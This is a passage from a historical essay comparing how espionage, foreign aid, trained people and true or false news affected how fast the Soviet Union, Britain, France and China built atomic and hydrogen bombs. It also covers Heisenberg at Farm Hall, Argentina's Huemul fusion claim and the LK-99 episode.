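If Soviet designers would still have had their own bomb ready in 1951 without seeing the American design, the theft saved about two years. The saving may have been smaller, because the designers slowed work on their own bomb to copy the American one, and a first bomb did not need to be so advanced. According to Shamberg, the 1951 bomb also used highly enriched uranium, so its date may reflect when the enrichment plants could supply the uranium rather than when the designers were ready.

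Other evidence points to a higher estimate. By 1951 the team had already built and exploded the copy, and had known for years from Fuchs about plutonium's spontaneous fission. A team without this experience and information would have been slower, and might have lost time on a plutonium gun. The 1951 test therefore makes it plausible that the design saved one or two years, but it is only a rough guide to what an unaided program would have done.

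### The forecast of 1953

In the United States, the Soviet test seemed to prove that something had gone badly wrong. Houghton (2013) writes in *The Principal Uncertainty* that intelligence officers, scientists and political leaders had agreed on 1953 as the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb. Holloway recalls widely differing estimates, so the consensus may have been looser, but few people in authority expected one by 1949.

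The forecasters did not know about Fuchs, who confessed only in January 1950, so their date was in effect a forecast for a program without him. The Soviet test came nearly four years before that date. Part of the gap is time the spies saved, and the rest is error about what the Soviet Union could do alone. The Joint Committee's estimate that spying saved 18 months would put an unaided test in early 1951, about two years before the forecast date. Even the later of Holloway's two dates, 1952, is a year before it. Espionage could explain the whole gap only if it had saved nearly four years, longer than any figure in the table, though the committee's was a minimum.

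Houghton blames the way the forecasts were made. During the war, a single organisation under General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, correctly judged that Germany was far from a bomb. The government broke it up afterwards, and several agencies then collected scraps of information on the Soviet Union. Their analysts filled the gaps with speculation or analogies to the American and German programs. Many officers and politicians also thought the Soviet Union was scientifically backward, while many scientists who had met Soviet colleagues before the war knew better.

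They also misjudged the uranium supply. In December 1945 Groves claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium, but the next year Soviet prospectors found large uranium deposits in eastern Germany.

The forecasters' most damaging gap in knowledge was probably the first Soviet reactor, which started up in December 1946 and which Stalin ordered his officials to keep secret. An analyst who knew of it and assumed that the Soviets would go from first reactor to first test as fast as the Americans had would have forecast a bomb for August 1949.

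## Britain, France and China: trained people, foreign aid and open science

The Soviet bomb program had a written description of an American bomb but nobody who had helped to build one. The next three countries to build a bomb had different kinds of help. Britain had scientists back from Los Alamos, and France had a few who had worked on reactors and plutonium in Canada during the war. China had hundreds of Soviet advisers and, for a time, the promise of a bomb to study. All three had known since Hiroshima that a bomb would work, so that knowledge cannot explain why some were faster than others.

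### Britain: experience without plants

In the summer of 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in research on the atomic bomb. When President Roosevelt proposed collaboration that August, Winston Churchill preferred to keep the British project separate. Within a year the Americans had overtaken the British, and in August 1943 the two leaders agreed to work together. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *British Nuclear Program* (2017), 19 scientists from the British project worked at Los Alamos, including Peierls, Fuchs and the mathematician William Penney.

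Roosevelt and Churchill later agreed to continue the collaboration after the war, but President Truman did not honour the agreement, and in 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which made American nuclear research secret. In 1947 Prime Minister Clement Attlee decided that Britain would build its own bomb, and in May Penney learned that he would lead the work. Although Penney had worked at Los Alamos and had seen the bombing of Nagasaki, his team took almost five and a half years to explode its first bomb, on 3 October 1952, inside the hull of a ship off the coast of Australia.

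One reason is that the British had seen only parts of the American project. General Groves disapproved of the collaboration and gave the British limited roles so that none of them would know about the whole project. Los Alamos also forbade foreign scientists to take notes. A reviewer of Brian Cathcart's history *Test of Greatness* in the London Review of Books thinks Penney probably understood the principles, components and testing of a plutonium bomb when he took charge. He did not know how to produce plutonium in quantity or turn the principles into an assembled weapon.

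Penney began by compiling what the returning scientists knew into a single document, "Plutonium Weapon – General Description". His team filled the remaining gaps by improvising and questioning visiting American scientists. Like Khariton in the Soviet Union, the British copied the Nagasaki bomb because they dared not risk a failure.

Experience at Los Alamos was much less useful to Christopher Hinton's engineers, who had to make the plutonium. Their first production reactor, at Windscale in north-west England, started up in 1950, and by 1952 it was yielding plutonium that Penney could use for the test later that year. A reactor in Canada supplied a little more. Even with complete drawings, Penney would therefore have had little plutonium for a bomb much before 1952. Histories of the designers can obscure this. Cathcart describes the making of the device in great detail, but his reviewer complains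 that readers learn next to nothing about how Britain refined the plutonium.

Penney also had trouble getting staff. He and his colleagues could find money, but they had to fight government departments for men. The knowledge the scientists had gained in America may have helped most here, by allowing a small group to do the design work.

Britain came close to getting American help again. After the Soviet test of 1949, the United States considered letting British scientists work there for a limited time. Then Fuchs, who had contributed his own notes to the British design, confessed to spying, and more spy cases followed. The talks collapsed, and the Americans refused to let Britain test its bomb in Nevada. Britain tested it in Australia instead, an operation the London reviewer describes as one of "nightmarish difficulty".

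### France: plutonium before a decision

French physicists were among the pioneers of the field. In May 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie and three colleagues secretly registered patents on the chain reaction, including one for a method of improving explosive charges. Lew Kowarski, one of the three, left for England when France fell and later worked on the first reactor in Canada. The chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt also joined the Canadian part of the wartime project, where he learned how to extract plutonium from uranium that had been in a reactor, but neither he nor Kowarski worked at Los Alamos.

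After the war the United States cut France off from the uranium of the Belgian Congo. American intelligence misjudged France's own supply, much as Groves misjudged the Soviet one, concluding in 1946 that France had no large deposits and could not start an atomic energy program soon. The new French Atomic Energy Commission responded to the cutoff by training prospectors, fifty of them in the first course. *The Road to Self-Reliance of the First French Atomic Bomb* (Li, 2022) describes how they walked in lines 25 metres apart, taking a reading with a radiation counter every five metres. In November 1948 they confirmed an important vein of uranium near Limoges.

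Kowarski's team started the first French reactor in 1948, two years after Kurchatov's. The Soviet Union had a bomb less than three years after its first reactor, but France took more than eleven. Opposition within the French programme explains more of this difference than the reactors do. Joliot-Curie, who ran the commission's research, opposed making bombs. The government dismissed him in 1950 because of his Communist Party membership and his role in the peace movement, but his successor, Francis Perrin, objected in 1951 to building reactors that produced plutonium, because they might have a military use.

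The government got the plutonium through a civilian energy plan. In July 1952 the National Assembly approved 37.7 billion francs over five years for two larger reactors and a plant to extract plutonium from their fuel. The plan did not mention weapons, but it would supply enough plutonium for five or six bombs by the end of the decade. The planners rejected enriched uranium because France lacked the money, the uranium and the knowledge to make it, whereas Goldschmidt already knew about plutonium. Perrin also pointed out that Britain had mastered enrichment and had still chosen plutonium for its power program. France thus learned from Britain's choice of route without needing secret information about how to follow it.

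Three French governments then decided in stages to build a bomb. Pierre Mendès France's government approved secret development work in December 1954, and the commission set up an office for it two days later. Billaud, who joined the office, remembers that it had five employees. Edgar Faure's government agreed a military budget of 100 billion francs in May 1955. In November 1956, after the Suez crisis, Guy Mollet's government charged the commission with building a device and testing it by 1961. Billaud blames the hesitation on the colonial wars in Indochina and Algeria, the rapid turnover of governments, and the opposition of most scientists.

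American documents date the French decision later. Richelson (2006), in *Intelligence and the French Nuclear Weapons Program*, writes that France had made no decision into the mid-1950s, and that this changed only after Mollet's government fell in 1957. Outsiders had reason to think the matter was open, because Mollet had publicly offered to forgo nuclear weapons if there was an early disarmament agreement. But 1957 is too late, given the secret agreement of 1956. Whether work began in 1954 or 1956 depends on whether one counts an office of five people as the start.

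The extraction plant began delivering plutonium to the weapons designers in November 1958, and France exploded its first bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960. In those fifteen months the designers had to learn how to shape and handle plutonium for a weapon, which the commission's civilian scientists could not teach them. Late in 1959 they changed an important quantity in the design, partly because of data from American colleagues.

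The French team succeeded at the first attempt, but they did not know how strong the explosion would be. They had aimed for 25 kilotons (the energy of 25,000 tons of TNT). The day before the test, the site received a new calculation that raised the estimate to between 40 and 60 kilotons. According to Billaud, the actual figure was 65. A team that copied the Nagasaki bomb would have had a much better idea what to expect.

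### China: what the Soviet advisers left behind

Self-reliance in nuclear weapons describes France better than China, although leaders of both countries spoke of it as something they had in common after establishing diplomatic relations in 1964. China's leaders approved a weapons program at a meeting on 15 January 1955, during a crisis over Taiwan in which the United States had threatened China with nuclear attack. Mao Zedong told the meeting that China could succeed alone, but that with Soviet assistance it must succeed.

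Soviet help was at first officially for peaceful purposes. Kurchatov had recommended it in a letter of April 1954, months before China decided to build a bomb. *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"* (Ichikawa, 2019) quotes the letter's forecast that the proposed equipment would put China ahead of France in experimental physics, behind only the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and Canada. The Soviet Union agreed in 1955 to supply a research reactor and a cyclotron, and both were running by the summer of 1958. Soviet geologists helped to look for uranium. Chinese physicists also worked at an international institute in Dubna, near Moscow, and China paid a fifth of its costs.

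On 15 October 1957 the Soviet Union and China signed an accord that covered weapons directly. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, argue that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was repaying Mao for supporting him against rivals in Moscow that summer. The Soviet Union promised a model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and uranium gas to start the enrichment plant. In the summer of 1958 Soviet weapon designers spent about six weeks in China explaining how a bomb works.

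In those lectures, each designer could speak only about the part he had worked on, and only as it was in the Soviet bomb of 1951. Soviet leaders refused to share anything newer. But the 1951 bomb was the Soviets' own improved design, so in this respect China learned from a better example than the Soviet Union had used in 1949.

China never received the model. It sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year while Soviet officials raised objections to the building where China meant to keep it. By then Khrushchev was angry that China had shelled an island held by Taiwan without consulting him, and he thought Mao too reckless to have the bomb. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet party leadership wrote to Beijing that it would not send the model or the design data. The Wilson Center's *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959) gives as the official reason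 that news of the transfer might wreck talks with the West on a nuclear test ban. The committee also argued that China would need at least two more years to produce material for a bomb and would have no use for the data until then. This argument was convenient, but it fits what had happened in the Soviet Union and Britain, where the design was ready before the plutonium.

The advisers stayed for another year. The last of those on the nuclear program had gone home by 23 August 1960. They took important blueprints with them, though some left documents for their Chinese colleagues.

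The Soviet contribution was large, though counts of the specialists differ. A former Chinese vice-minister remembered more than 1,000 in the nuclear ministry, while a Russian source gives 640. About 260 Chinese engineers had trained in nuclear engineering and design. The head of the main physics institute recalled that it grew from about 60 nuclear physicists to 6,000 between May 1957 and November 1959, though the larger figure presumably includes other staff. According to the Nuclear Museum, the weapons laboratory was a replica of the Soviet one.

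The Soviet Union had promised to help China with 30 industrial projects, but only nine were complete in September 1960. Nine others had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. China also had to work out for itself how to produce reactor fuel, and the Soviets had withheld the technology for the porous barriers that gaseous diffusion depends on.

Progress on two of these projects probably determined what kind of bomb China built. When the advisers left, the main part of the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was essentially finished, but builders had only laid the foundations of the reactor that was to make plutonium. Ichikawa suggests this helps explain why China gave priority to uranium. Its first bomb used uranium, unlike the first bombs of the other four countries. The advisers left because of a political quarrel, so the timing of their departure didn't depend on how far either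 project had progressed.

China also had physicists who had studied in the West. In his letter, Kurchatov praised several of them, including a former student of the German physicist Max Born. Ichikawa identifies him as Peng Huanwu, who in 1961 became a deputy director of the institute that designed the bomb. Peng's training came from open universities in Europe rather than from government aid.

Soviet and Chinese accounts disagree about how much the aid mattered. Soviet officials claimed to have shortened the Chinese program by at least 15 years, which would mean that China could not have tested a bomb before 1979 without help. *China's Nuclear Programme* concludes that China did not depend on the Soviets, citing a study by two Chinese scholars, Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng, who found that China was still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviets withdrew. But that finding shows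 only that China could finish without further help, not that it could have done without the previous five years of help. Shen and Xia argue that the withdrawal may have delayed the first bomb, but that China could not have tested one in 1964 without the earlier agreements.

It is easier to put an upper limit on the time China lost by not getting the model. According to *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024), Chinese designers began serious work on the bomb early in 1960 and submitted a preliminary theoretical design in March 1963. The model and blueprints might have spared them much of those three years, but the test could have come that much earlier only if the Lanzhou plant had also supplied the enriched uranium sooner. China's leaders had expected a much longer delay. In July 1959 they allowed eight years to develop a bomb on their own, and they tested one on 16 October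 1964, after a little over five.

### Did more help mean a shorter program?

The table gives the dates of each country's decision to build a bomb and its first test, along with any help it had from countries that had already built one. It includes the American program for comparison, which received reports and scientists from Britain before any country had built a bomb. The American decision date is when Roosevelt approved an all-out research effort.

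| Country | Decision | First test | Years between | News that a bomb works | Written knowledge | Object | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 1941 | July 1945 | 3¾ | no | no | no | no |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 | yes | stolen design, Smyth Report | no | no |
| Britain | by May 1947 | October 1952 | about 5½ | yes | pooled notes from Los Alamos | no | yes, from Los Alamos |
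| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5 | yes | mostly published work | no | a few, from Canada |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9¾ | yes | Soviet plans and documents, without the bomb data | plants and equipment, no bomb | yes, Soviet advisers until 1960 |

Countries with more channels of help from earlier programs did not have shorter programs. The United States had no first mover to help it and was the fastest, while China had the most channels and took the longest. Among the followers, the Soviet Union had less first-hand experience than Britain, but its program was about a year and a half shorter.

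China asked for so much help because it started with the weakest industry of the five, so it would be wrong to infer that help slows programs down.

The order of the followers also depends on the start date chosen. Counted from the agreement of November 1956, France took only three years and three months, less than any other country in the table, but its plutonium reactors were already under way by then because of the civilian plan. The Soviet figure would rise to six and a half years if counted from February 1943. The Chinese figure would fall to seven years if counted from the accord of October 1957, but China's is the only program that is slow from every reasonable start date.

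Resources and urgency explain the Soviet lead over Britain better than knowledge does. Both countries worked from the Nagasaki design and had Fuchs's help. But Kurchatov could spend freely and use prison labour, while Penney had to compete for staff in a democracy rebuilding after the war. The Soviet production reactor started up less than three years after the decision, and a bomb followed in 14 months. Britain took about three years to reach the same stage and about two more to test a bomb.

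The effect of knowing the design is clearer in the last stage, after plutonium became available. Kurchatov tested a bomb four to five months after receiving his first piece of plutonium. The French designers, who had no bomb to copy and no colleague who had made one, needed fifteen months from their first delivery. Part of the gap may be due to how fast each country's plants produced plutonium, so ten months is a rough upper limit on the time the stolen design saved at that stage.

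## Followers who had only the news, true or false

Britain, France and China all knew that a bomb worked, but each also had other help, so their programs can't show how much the news alone helped. Many scientists thought the news helped most. In the autumn of 1945 Time's *Heads Up* quoted the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, a group from the bomb project, who wrote that the greatest secret about the bomb was that "it was possible to develop it successfully." They expected other countries to need two to five years. A memorandum from that winter, in a collection of nuclear documents published by ICAAD, a human-rights group, argued that the only way to keep a device secret is to hide its existence. By that rule, the bomb could no longer be kept secret after the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

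"This was the great disclosure, an atomic bomb could be ..." wrote Smyth, the physicist who wrote the official history of the Manhattan Project, in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962). He argued that by 1940 physicists everywhere knew that an explosive chain reaction in uranium might be possible, understood the methods for separating uranium-235, and expected plutonium to behave like uranium-235. They did not know whether a practical weapon could be made. Smyth thought that spying and American publications had probably mattered much less to other countries than a knowledge of basic principles and the certainty of success.

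Smyth was defending his own report against the charge that it had revealed too much, so he had a reason to play down publications. The Chicago scientists were also less clear than the quotation suggests, since they said in the same statement that the Smyth Report had revealed "the most essential secret" by describing the road that development had to take. Testing the claim about the news requires people who knew the principles, heard of the success, and learned little else.

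### Farm Hall

The ten German scientists interned at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, came close to having only the news. Most of them had worked on uranium during the war. According to Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, the BBC reports of Hiroshima contained very little scientific information. British intelligence had hidden microphones in the house, so there is an hour-by-hour record of how the scientists interpreted the news.

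Excerpts in Bernstein and Cassidy's *Bomb Apologetics* record Heisenberg's reaction at dinner on 6 August. He asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium. When the others said no, he decided that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms and that some American amateur had fooled the authorities. He could believe that the Allies had ten tons of slightly enriched uranium, but not ten tons of pure uranium-235. Otto Hahn, the chemist whose experiments had led to the discovery of fission, objected that Heisenberg used to say 50 kilograms would be enough. Heisenberg replied that it might take 50, 500 or 5,000, and that nobody knew the order of magnitude.

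The nine o'clock bulletin ended his disbelief, and the group immediately started guessing how the Allies had done it. In German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, the chemist Paul Harteck suggests huge numbers of mass spectrographs, instruments that use magnets to sort atoms by weight, or else a process using light. The physicist Karl Wirtz suggests light or diffusion. The Allies had used both magnets and diffusion, but the internees had no way to tell. As in the search model, they now knew for certain that success was possible, but not which route led to it.

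The news also misled the German scientists about plutonium. Harteck had mentioned the reactor route at dinner, but the next day Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger colleague of Heisenberg's, inferred from a newspaper that the Allies had no working reactor. Heisenberg thought the German reactor work might make money. In fact the Americans had been running reactors since 1942, and two days later they dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

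Late on 6 August Heisenberg explained to Hahn how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. Each fission releases about two neutrons, so the number of neutrons doubles at every step. After 80 doublings there are about 10²⁴, enough to split roughly a kilogram of uranium. Heisenberg assumed that a neutron travels about 6 centimetres between collisions and then goes off in a random direction. After 80 steps it is typically 6 × √80 ≈ 54 centimetres from where it began. He concluded that the uranium had to be a ball of that radius, weighing "about a ton."

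A ball that size would actually weigh about 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry. The reasoning was also wrong, because a chain reaction doesn't need to keep every neutron inside for 80 steps. It can continue as long as fission produces more neutrons than escape through the surface, and a ball whose radius is close to the distance a neutron travels between collisions can achieve that.

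On 14 August Heisenberg gave his fellow internees a lecture with a much better theory. He now put the radius at 6.2 centimetres, or about 19 kilograms, so his estimate of the mass had fallen almost 700-fold in eight days. Physics World calls the new figure very good, while Walker says it was still inaccurate. Heisenberg had no precise measurement of how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, and he could not have deduced one from the bombing of Hiroshima.

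### What Heisenberg had known before

Some of the surviving estimates attributed to Heisenberg suggest that he understood the bomb before August 1945, and others suggest that he did not. If he had misunderstood it, he corrected an error that had lasted for years within a week of hearing the news. Otherwise, he learned no physics from the news.

| When | Amount of uranium-235 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
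| 1940 to 1942 | a few kilograms | the inventor Manfred von Ardenne's memoirs |
| Early 1942 | 10 to 100 kilograms | an anonymous report to the German army |
| June 1942 | "about the size of a pineapple" | later recollections of a meeting |
| Before August 1945 | 50 kilograms | Hahn's remark at Farm Hall |
| 6 August 1945 | one or more tons | recorded conversation |
| 14 August 1945 | about 19 kilograms, from the radius | recorded lecture |

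The historian Paul Lawrence Rose argued that Heisenberg had made the 54-centimetre mistake by 1940 and never corrected it during the war. An article in Europhysics News (2007) accepts this and contrasts it with a British error. In 1940 Peierls and his colleague Otto Frisch used the right equation with overly favourable numbers, and concluded that a bomb needed only about a pound of uranium-235. According to the article, the German error helped push the bomb into the background, while the British one won the project top priority. A mistake, as well as a success, could therefore lead people to believe that a bomb was feasible.

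Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, reject Rose's reading of Heisenberg's reports. They conclude that Heisenberg knew the critical mass was in kilograms and hid this at Farm Hall because he suspected microphones and wanted to use German research to bargain. They suggest that the 54-centimetre calculation he gave Hahn was simplified for a chemist. But Heisenberg had laughed at the idea of microphones a month earlier, and he already knew the Allies had a bomb when he gave Hahn the calculation. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, prefers a simpler explanation, that Heisenberg had spent three years on other things and forgotten the critical mass. Gottstein had worked for many years at Heisenberg's institute and wrote partly to defend him.

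Hahn's remark is the best evidence that Heisenberg had once given a smaller figure, because Hahn made it spontaneously and to Heisenberg's face. Yet Heisenberg also told Hahn that he had never worked out the amount, because he never believed anyone could obtain pure uranium-235. Both statements can be true if he had made a rough estimate without a theory behind it. McCauley (2024), in *Heisenberg's 1939 reactor theory, Serber's 1943 Los Alamos Primer*, supports this. The formula in the August lecture was identical to one that Heisenberg had derived for a reactor in 1939 and misinterpreted. After Hiroshima, he could apply it to a bomb in a week because he had already done most of the mathematics.

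This did not bring a German bomb any closer. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's book, points out that building a bomb takes far more than calculating how much uranium it needs. Heisenberg said that night that the whole problem was separating the isotopes, the different forms of uranium. Weizsäcker and Wirtz thought the Soviet Union would need at least ten years.

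The news might have had more effect in Berlin in 1942, when the scientists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take at least three to five years and the government dropped the idea. At Farm Hall, Heisenberg said that they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 men. The physicist Erich Bagge thought that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed, the physicists would have had their heads cut off. An earlier American success would have removed much of that risk. Some caution is needed with these remarks, because within days the group had settled on a flattering story that they had never wanted a bomb. Bagge, however, called Weizsäcker's version of that story absurd on the first night.

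### Argentina's fusion reactor

A false announcement allows a cleaner test than a true one, because followers cannot learn a working method from a device that does not work. Whatever they achieve afterwards must come from their own knowledge.

On 24 March 1951 President Juan Perón announced that Argentina had achieved the "controlled liberation of atomic energy" from hydrogen. He meant controlled fusion, releasing the energy of a hydrogen bomb slowly enough to run a power station. *Proyecto Huemul*, from the international fusion project ITER, describes how Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born scientist, had persuaded Perón to build a secret laboratory on a lake island in the Andes. It cost the equivalent of about 250 million euros. Richter had fed hydrogen into an electric arc and taken the clicks of a Geiger counter as proof of fusion. Scientists abroad soon dismissed the claim, and Richter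 eventually went to jail.

Lyman Spitzer, an astrophysicist at Princeton, heard the news from his father by telephone before a skiing holiday in Colorado. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, he wondered how it was done. Fusion needs a gas so hot that any solid container would cool it, and Spitzer spent the holiday thinking about how magnetic fields could hold the gas instead. He knew that a simple ring-shaped field would let the gas escape, so he thought of twisting the ring into a figure eight. On 12 May, seven weeks after Perón's announcement, he sent the Atomic Energy Commission a proposal for a machine he called the stellarator. By July he had $50,000 for a year's work.

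Hammett (2024), in *Lyman Spitzer's Legacy of Innovation in the Quest for Fusion Energy*, explains why Spitzer could move so fast on the question Richter's claim raised. He was unusually well prepared for it, having studied hot gas between the stars for several years and recently heard lectures by Hannes Alfvén, a leading authority on such gases. He had also been planning theoretical work on hydrogen bombs.

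The Soviet physicists Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm had already worked out the basic concept of a magnetic fusion reactor by late 1950, according to Energy Encyclopedia's *Tokamak Invention*, which says that the Argentine news sped up the Soviet work. Shafranov (2001), in *The initial period in the history of nuclear fusion research*, dates the government's decree on the research to 5 May 1951, six weeks after Perón spoke. The timing fits that claim, but the proposal was already in progress, and the decree might have come that year anyway.

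Neither program's quick start led to a power station. Spitzer's first small stellarator ran in 1953, but the larger ones lost heat far too quickly. In 1968 Soviet scientists reported much better results from their own design, the tokamak, in which an electric current through the gas helps to confine it. A British team took a laser to Russia and confirmed the reported temperature. Princeton then converted its biggest stellarator into a tokamak in four months. This time the news was true, the design was known, and Princeton already had a machine to convert. Even so, a later and much larger Princeton tokamak produced only about 0.3 units of fusion power for each unit of heating power in 1995.

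### A Soviet bomber and a superconductor

In the Argentine case the news helped to start work, but the United States had already been studying nuclear-powered aircraft for twelve years when *Aviation Week* reported on 1 December 1958 that the Soviet Union was flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber. Smithsonian Magazine's *The World Wasn't Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025) describes an early Massachusetts Institute of Technology study which found that nuclear flight was possible but that newer technology would probably make the aircraft obsolete. The *Aviation Week* report therefore mattered mainly as news that a rival was ahead, by four years in the magazine's estimate, and less as proof that such a bomber could fly.

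The pressure came immediately. Senator Dennis Chávez promised President Eisenhower all the money he wanted for a nuclear aircraft, according to *Atom-Powered Bomber*, a press report in New Zealand's newspaper archive, Papers Past. Nine days after the story appeared, Eisenhower told reporters that there was no reliable evidence of any such Soviet flight, according to Ingenium's *Fakes that pay off*. He was right, but Aviation Week's *1958*, a look back at what the magazine now calls an elaborate hoax, says the story helped extend American funding for a few more years. Long-range missiles then made the idea obsolete, as the early study had more or less predicted.

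Soviet planners had already misread an American test in a similar way. From 1955 to 1957 the US Air Force flew a bomber with a small reactor on board to test radiation shielding, but the reactor never powered the aircraft. CIA's *Swallow and Caspian Sea* cites a Russian account in which Soviet intelligence took one of these flights as a step towards a nuclear-powered aircraft, and says this influenced Soviet weapons planners. Both countries spent money in response to a rival's nuclear-powered aircraft that did not exist, and neither ever flew one.

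In July 2023 a South Korean group announced that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance, at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Nobody had found a material that did this. The group published its recipe, which needed only common ingredients and a furnace, and laboratories around the world began to make samples within days. By mid-August they had explained the apparent signs of superconductivity. An impurity, copper sulfide, caused the sudden drop in resistance, and ordinary magnetism made some fragments partly lift off a magnet. Researchers in Stuttgart grew pure crystals of LK-99, which turned out to be insulators.

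This claim came with a recipe, so researchers could test it quickly, and most of the work it prompted was checking. Richter had given no usable method, so Spitzer had to invent one, and that started a research program that outlasted Richter's claim. With only one example of each, the difference may be due to chance. Historians are also more likely to write about false claims that led to something than about those nobody acted on, so these cases probably overstate how often false news has lasting effects.

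These cases show that news can redirect money and attention whether or not it is true. Fast technical progress was rarer, and came from people who already had most of what they needed. Spitzer had his work on hot gases, and Heisenberg had his 1939 formula. The French designers had known for years that hydrogen bombs worked, but were still looking for a method.

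## From fission bomb to hydrogen bomb in five countries

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France each had to find that method. All five already had a working fission bomb and mainly lacked an idea. After the first American hydrogen bomb exploded on 1 November 1952, the other four knew that the idea existed. If they had needed only that news, all four should have been quick, and the last, which had better computers, should have been the quickest.

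The table gives the number of months from each country's first fission test to its first test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb, the modern type, which designers can make almost as powerful as they like. The last column shows how the interval changes if it ends at another test that some accounts treat as the first.

| Country | First fission test | First two-stage test | Months | Other end points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
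| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 87 | none |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 75 | August 1953: 47 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 61 | May 1957: 55; April 1958: 67 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 102 | none |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 32 | December 1966: 26 |

The time from first fission bomb to first hydrogen bomb was shorter for the Soviet Union than for the United States, and shorter still for Britain. France took the longest, and China took less than a third as long as France.

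### Which test counts

In August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb about 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki, and announced that it had a hydrogen bomb. The designers called it the layer cake. An American panel led by Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, studied the debris and, according to History News Network, objected to calling it a hydrogen bomb. Bethe wrote in *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) that the Soviet Union tested a design like the American one three years after the United States, not ten months after, as people usually said.

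Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, think that American experts have been too dismissive of the layer cake, the bomb the Soviets tested in 1953. It got about a fifth of its energy from fusion, but so did the American device of 1952, which weighed some 80 tons and was useless as a weapon. The Soviet bomb could be dropped from an aircraft. The date of the first Soviet hydrogen bomb mattered in Washington because an early one would have supported the charge that Oppenheimer had delayed the American program. But the Soviet designers struggled to make the layer cake more powerful, and gave it up after their two-stage bomb worked in 1955. So 1953 is the better date for when they had a usable weapon with some fusion in it, and 1955 for when they had the two-stage idea.

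The date of Britain's first hydrogen bomb is disputed because accounts differ on how well the early tests worked. Billaud uses the test of 15 May 1957, which the government described as in the megaton range (about as strong as a million tons of TNT). *Questions on the British H-Bomb* (Norris, 1992) concluded that this test and another in June had not worked as planned. After the June test, William Cook, who ran the hydrogen bomb program, told the task force commander, "We haven't got it quite right." The British tested an improved device on 8 November, and most histories now use that date. A 1992 article in the London Review of Books argued that even this was probably a large fission bomb, and that Britain first tested a real hydrogen bomb on 28 April 1958. Britain had still not published the strength of the 1957 explosions when these two accounts appeared, so they rely on obituaries, memoirs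 and American documents.

China tested its design at reduced strength on 28 December 1966 and at full strength the following June. Zhang and many Chinese experts date China's hydrogen bomb from the December test. Whichever dates are used, the interval between fission bomb and hydrogen bomb does not shrink steadily from one country to the next. Britain took longer than the Soviet Union if the earliest dates are used, and France was the slowest on any of them.

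Two more countries claim to have taken the same step. India tested its first fission device in May 1974 and announced a thermonuclear test in May 1998. Foreign seismologists thought the explosion was weaker than India said, and in 2009 K. Santhanam, a defence scientist who had helped run the tests, said publicly that the thermonuclear device had largely failed. The Indian government rejected this. India held no tests between 1974 and 1998, so the 24-year gap reflects its policy more than the difficulty of the work. North Korea took almost eleven years, from October 2006 to September 2017, if the large explosion of 2017 was the two-stage bomb that it announced.

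### A stolen idea that did not work

American physicists had been thinking about a hydrogen bomb, a concept they called the Super, since 1942. In April 1946 the physicist Edward Teller, its main advocate, chaired a secret conference at Los Alamos to review it. Fuchs attended, two months before he returned to Britain, and later described the work in detail to Soviet intelligence.

When Fuchs confessed in January 1950, many Americans concluded that Moscow might be ahead. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) argue in *The H-Bomb* that the case influenced President Truman's order that March for an all-out program. Within months, new calculations showed that the Super would not work. Bethe wrote in a secret 1952 history that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong." Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different idea, which the Americans tested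 20 months later. Bethe thought they had reached it partly by accident, and that anyone starting from Fuchs's information would have failed as the Americans first did.

In the search model, a stolen recipe always saves time because it comes from someone who has succeeded. Fuchs took the recipe for the Super from people who had not yet succeeded, so it could have slowed the Soviet program. Soviet physicists studied their own version of the Super alongside the layer cake, but nobody has worked out how much effort this diverted from other work.

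Teller disagreed with Bethe, saying that the Super was closer to the successful design than Bethe allowed and that Fuchs himself had worked on research that later proved crucial. Both men had a stake in the answer. If Fuchs had given away nothing useful, Oppenheimer had been right to doubt Teller's early schemes, but if Fuchs had given away a great deal, the delays that Teller blamed on Oppenheimer looked dangerous.

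*Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (De Geer, 2018) offers some support for Teller. At a conference near Moscow in 1996, De Geer heard Vladimir Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence chief, say that he had collected papers from Fuchs in London on 13 March 1948. The papers included a patent that Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had filed at Los Alamos in 1946. It contained one element of the later solution.

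If Barkovsky was right, Soviet intelligence had a piece of the answer almost six years before any Soviet physicist is known to have written down the two-stage idea. The Americans had the same patent in their files and took almost five years to use what was in it. De Geer blames the delays on commitment to other approaches, Teller's to the Super and the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov's to the layer cake, which Sakharov had invented.

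### Clues in the fallout

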